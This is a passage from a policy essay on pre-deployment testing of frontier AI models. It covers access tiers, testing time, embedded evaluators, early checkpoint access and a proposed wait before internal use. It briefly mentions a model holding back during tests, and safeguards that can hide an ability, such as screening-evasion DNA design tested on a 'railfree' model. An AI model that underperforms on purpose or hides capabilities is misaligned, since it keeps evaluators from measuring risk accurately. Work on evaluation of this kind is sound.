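| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant capability jumps |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

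The proposal presents its access levels as corresponding to the Code's three standards for appropriate access: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. A developer could use AL2 or AL3 for its largest advances and still give evaluators only a few days for testing, since evaluation time is a separate part of the framework. The proposal therefore makes testing deeper for larger capability jumps, but not necessarily longer.

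Deeper access can make up for a short testing period when a safeguard is hiding an ability. For the assessment described in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI turned off its biological content filters and also supplied a "railfree" version of the model, without the usual trained refusals. One test asked the model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools used by synthetic DNA companies. The launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree version set a new high score, although its method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. Evaluators with only the launch candidate could have spent weeks trying to get around its refusals and still not have measured this ability.

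Information from the developer can also save evaluators time. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably spared SecureBio some trial and error. If evaluators can read a model's reasoning, they can more easily tell whether it failed because it refused, held back or couldn't do the task. The developer's own results can also show them which tests are worth repeating. However, even white-box access doesn't give evaluators harder tasks or a finished scaffold.

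Deeper access is also riskier when the model is more capable. A malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack, and an evaluator who can see token probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. But these precautions take staff time, and if a developer starts on them in release week, evaluators will lose days they need for testing. Agreeing on a standard such as AEF-1 beforehand would leave less to negotiate.

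The European Commission may get deep access for its own evaluations. Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April would give it access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. If the Commission adopts them in that form, the depth of its tests will depend less on what the developer offers.

### Testing before there is a launch date

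Testing time is short partly because evaluators usually start just before a launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for earlier evaluations and better forecasts of a model's capabilities before training begins. A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, and thieves could steal its weights. Even a 20-day evaluation may therefore come too late if it is timed for the public launch.

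In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups run safety assessments during training as well as before launch. It was in talks with organisations including METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company hadn't named a partner or set terms of access. Ten days earlier, though, Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. By November, at least one such arrangement was planned, with Apollo due to spend four months inside the company.

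Anthropic named its first partner sooner, announcing in mid-September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In October it gave METR employee-level access too. According to Constantin, Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that the money for evaluations should come from pooled or government funds, but neither source exists yet. An embedded evaluator with a commercial stake in the developer might have plenty of time to test and still be reluctant to publish an unwelcome result.

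For capability measurement, the main benefit of early access is that evaluators can do the slow work before the final version arrives. If they get a checkpoint eight weeks before release and the final version one week before, they can spend seven weeks learning how the model behaves, writing harder tasks and improving the scaffold, then use the last week to rerun the tests. Their five working days with the final version then produce a much better measurement than they would without that preparation.

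An embedded team can also choose which models get the most attention. With 240 working days and 12 releases in a year, it could spend 20 days on each release, or ten days on each of ten minor updates and 70 on each of the two largest advances. The second plan would give larger jumps more testing time even without a rule requiring it. However, the evaluators would have to recognise the large advances early, and the developer would have to let them set their own priorities.

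A model can change while evaluators are testing it. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment and reported results for the representative launch candidate and its railfree version. This is sensible if the last checkpoint arrives early enough for a full rerun.

METR's periodic Frontier Risk Report, produced in May 2026, also separates assessment from individual launches. A regular schedule gives evaluators time to plan, and their testing time doesn't shrink when a developer brings a launch forward. But a model released just after one assessment may not be assessed until the next. If assessments took place every six months, a model released at a random time would wait three months on average. A schedule alone also doesn't give evaluators extra time for large capability jumps, so a developer would still need a way to trigger an early assessment.

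### A wait before internal use

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the developer might already be working with something considerably more capable by the time evaluators finish.

OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use Astra or similar models. Wang's proposal of November 2026 would require developers to wait a fixed period, starting at 10 days, before internally using any model substantially more capable than the last one cleared. This would guarantee evaluators time to test large jumps, but the period would be short compared with the European example. If these are calendar days, they include only six to eight weekdays.

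Comparing each model with the last one cleared prevents a developer from avoiding the wait by advancing in small steps. Suppose an advance of 8 points triggers the wait and a developer makes four updates of 2 points each. If the rule compared each update with the one before, none would trigger the wait. But the fourth update is 8 points above the last cleared model, so it does. Comparing with the last cleared model also helps when training has no clear breaks between versions, because the number of checkpoints doesn't affect the result.

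A ten-day delay is modest for the field as a whole, since at 14 ECI points a year the frontier rises by about 0.4 points in that time. The delay could set back one company much more if its researchers rely heavily on AI, because they would have to keep using the older model while competitors might already be using newer ones. The company would then have a strong reason to argue that its new model wasn't "substantially" more capable. As with tiered testing, the rule needs to specify which skill is measured, on what scale, and how much to allow for what the first test may have missed.

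Once a model crosses the trigger, a fixed wait gives a jump of 8 points the same time as one of 16. To see what a rising scale might look like, suppose that the shortfall before any elicitation is proportional to the jump J, and that every 10 working days of elicitation halve it. To keep the remaining shortfall constant, the working time t must satisfy

t = t₀ + 10 × log₂(J / J₀),

where t₀ is the right amount of time for a reference jump J₀. Each doubling of the jump then requires another 10 working days. If 10 days are right for a jump of 4 points, a jump of 8 needs 20 days and a jump of 16 needs 30. The numbers are invented, but the scale shows that a rule could respond to large jumps without demanding impossibly long tests. With a fixed 20 days, the 16-point model would have twice the remaining shortfall of the 8-point one.

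Any wait before internal use is also difficult to check from outside because, unlike a model's release date, the date a company's researchers begin using it isn't public. Embedded evaluators could confirm that date if the company let them see its internal usage records.
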